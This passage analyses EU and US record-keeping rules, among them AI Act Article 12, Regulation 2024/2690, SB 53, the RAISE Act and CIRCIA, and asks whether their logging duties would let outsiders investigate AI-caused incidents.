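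*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, posted on the Commission's Futurium platform, argues that Article 12 calls for records that a stranger can verify without trusting the operator, even though its wording asks only for logs. It recommends signed receipts for each action, with sequence numbers to expose gaps, and a checking program that shares no code with the program that made the receipts.

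These are good engineering ideas, but they are not in the law. The author also promotes a tool of this kind, though the specification and the checker are open. Like a hash chain, a signed receipt would preserve a false output without showing that it is false, and an action that bypassed the system would have no receipt.

Regulation 2024/2690 comes closest among EU rules to requiring flow records. NIS2 required the Commission to adopt it for certain digital businesses, including cloud and data centre companies, online marketplaces and social networks. Where appropriate, their logs should include relevant inbound and outbound network traffic, and record when logging is started, stopped or paused. The companies must also back up the logs, protect them from unauthorised access or changes, and synchronise their clocks.

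That regulation covers much of what an investigator would need after an AI-caused incident. But it lets each company choose the retention period, does not rule out sampling, and requires protection against changes but not a way for outsiders to detect them. It would apply to an AI developer only if the developer also ran one of the listed services. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to keep network logs.

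CIRCIA may add a duty to preserve records in the United States. Under the 2024 proposal, an organisation that reports an incident would have to keep relevant logs, network data and information about stolen data for at least two years, and take reasonable steps to protect them from deletion and alteration. The duty would begin only after an incident and would not require organisations to create records they do not already have. An organisation that had never recorded its outgoing traffic could therefore comply fully and still be unable to say what data left.
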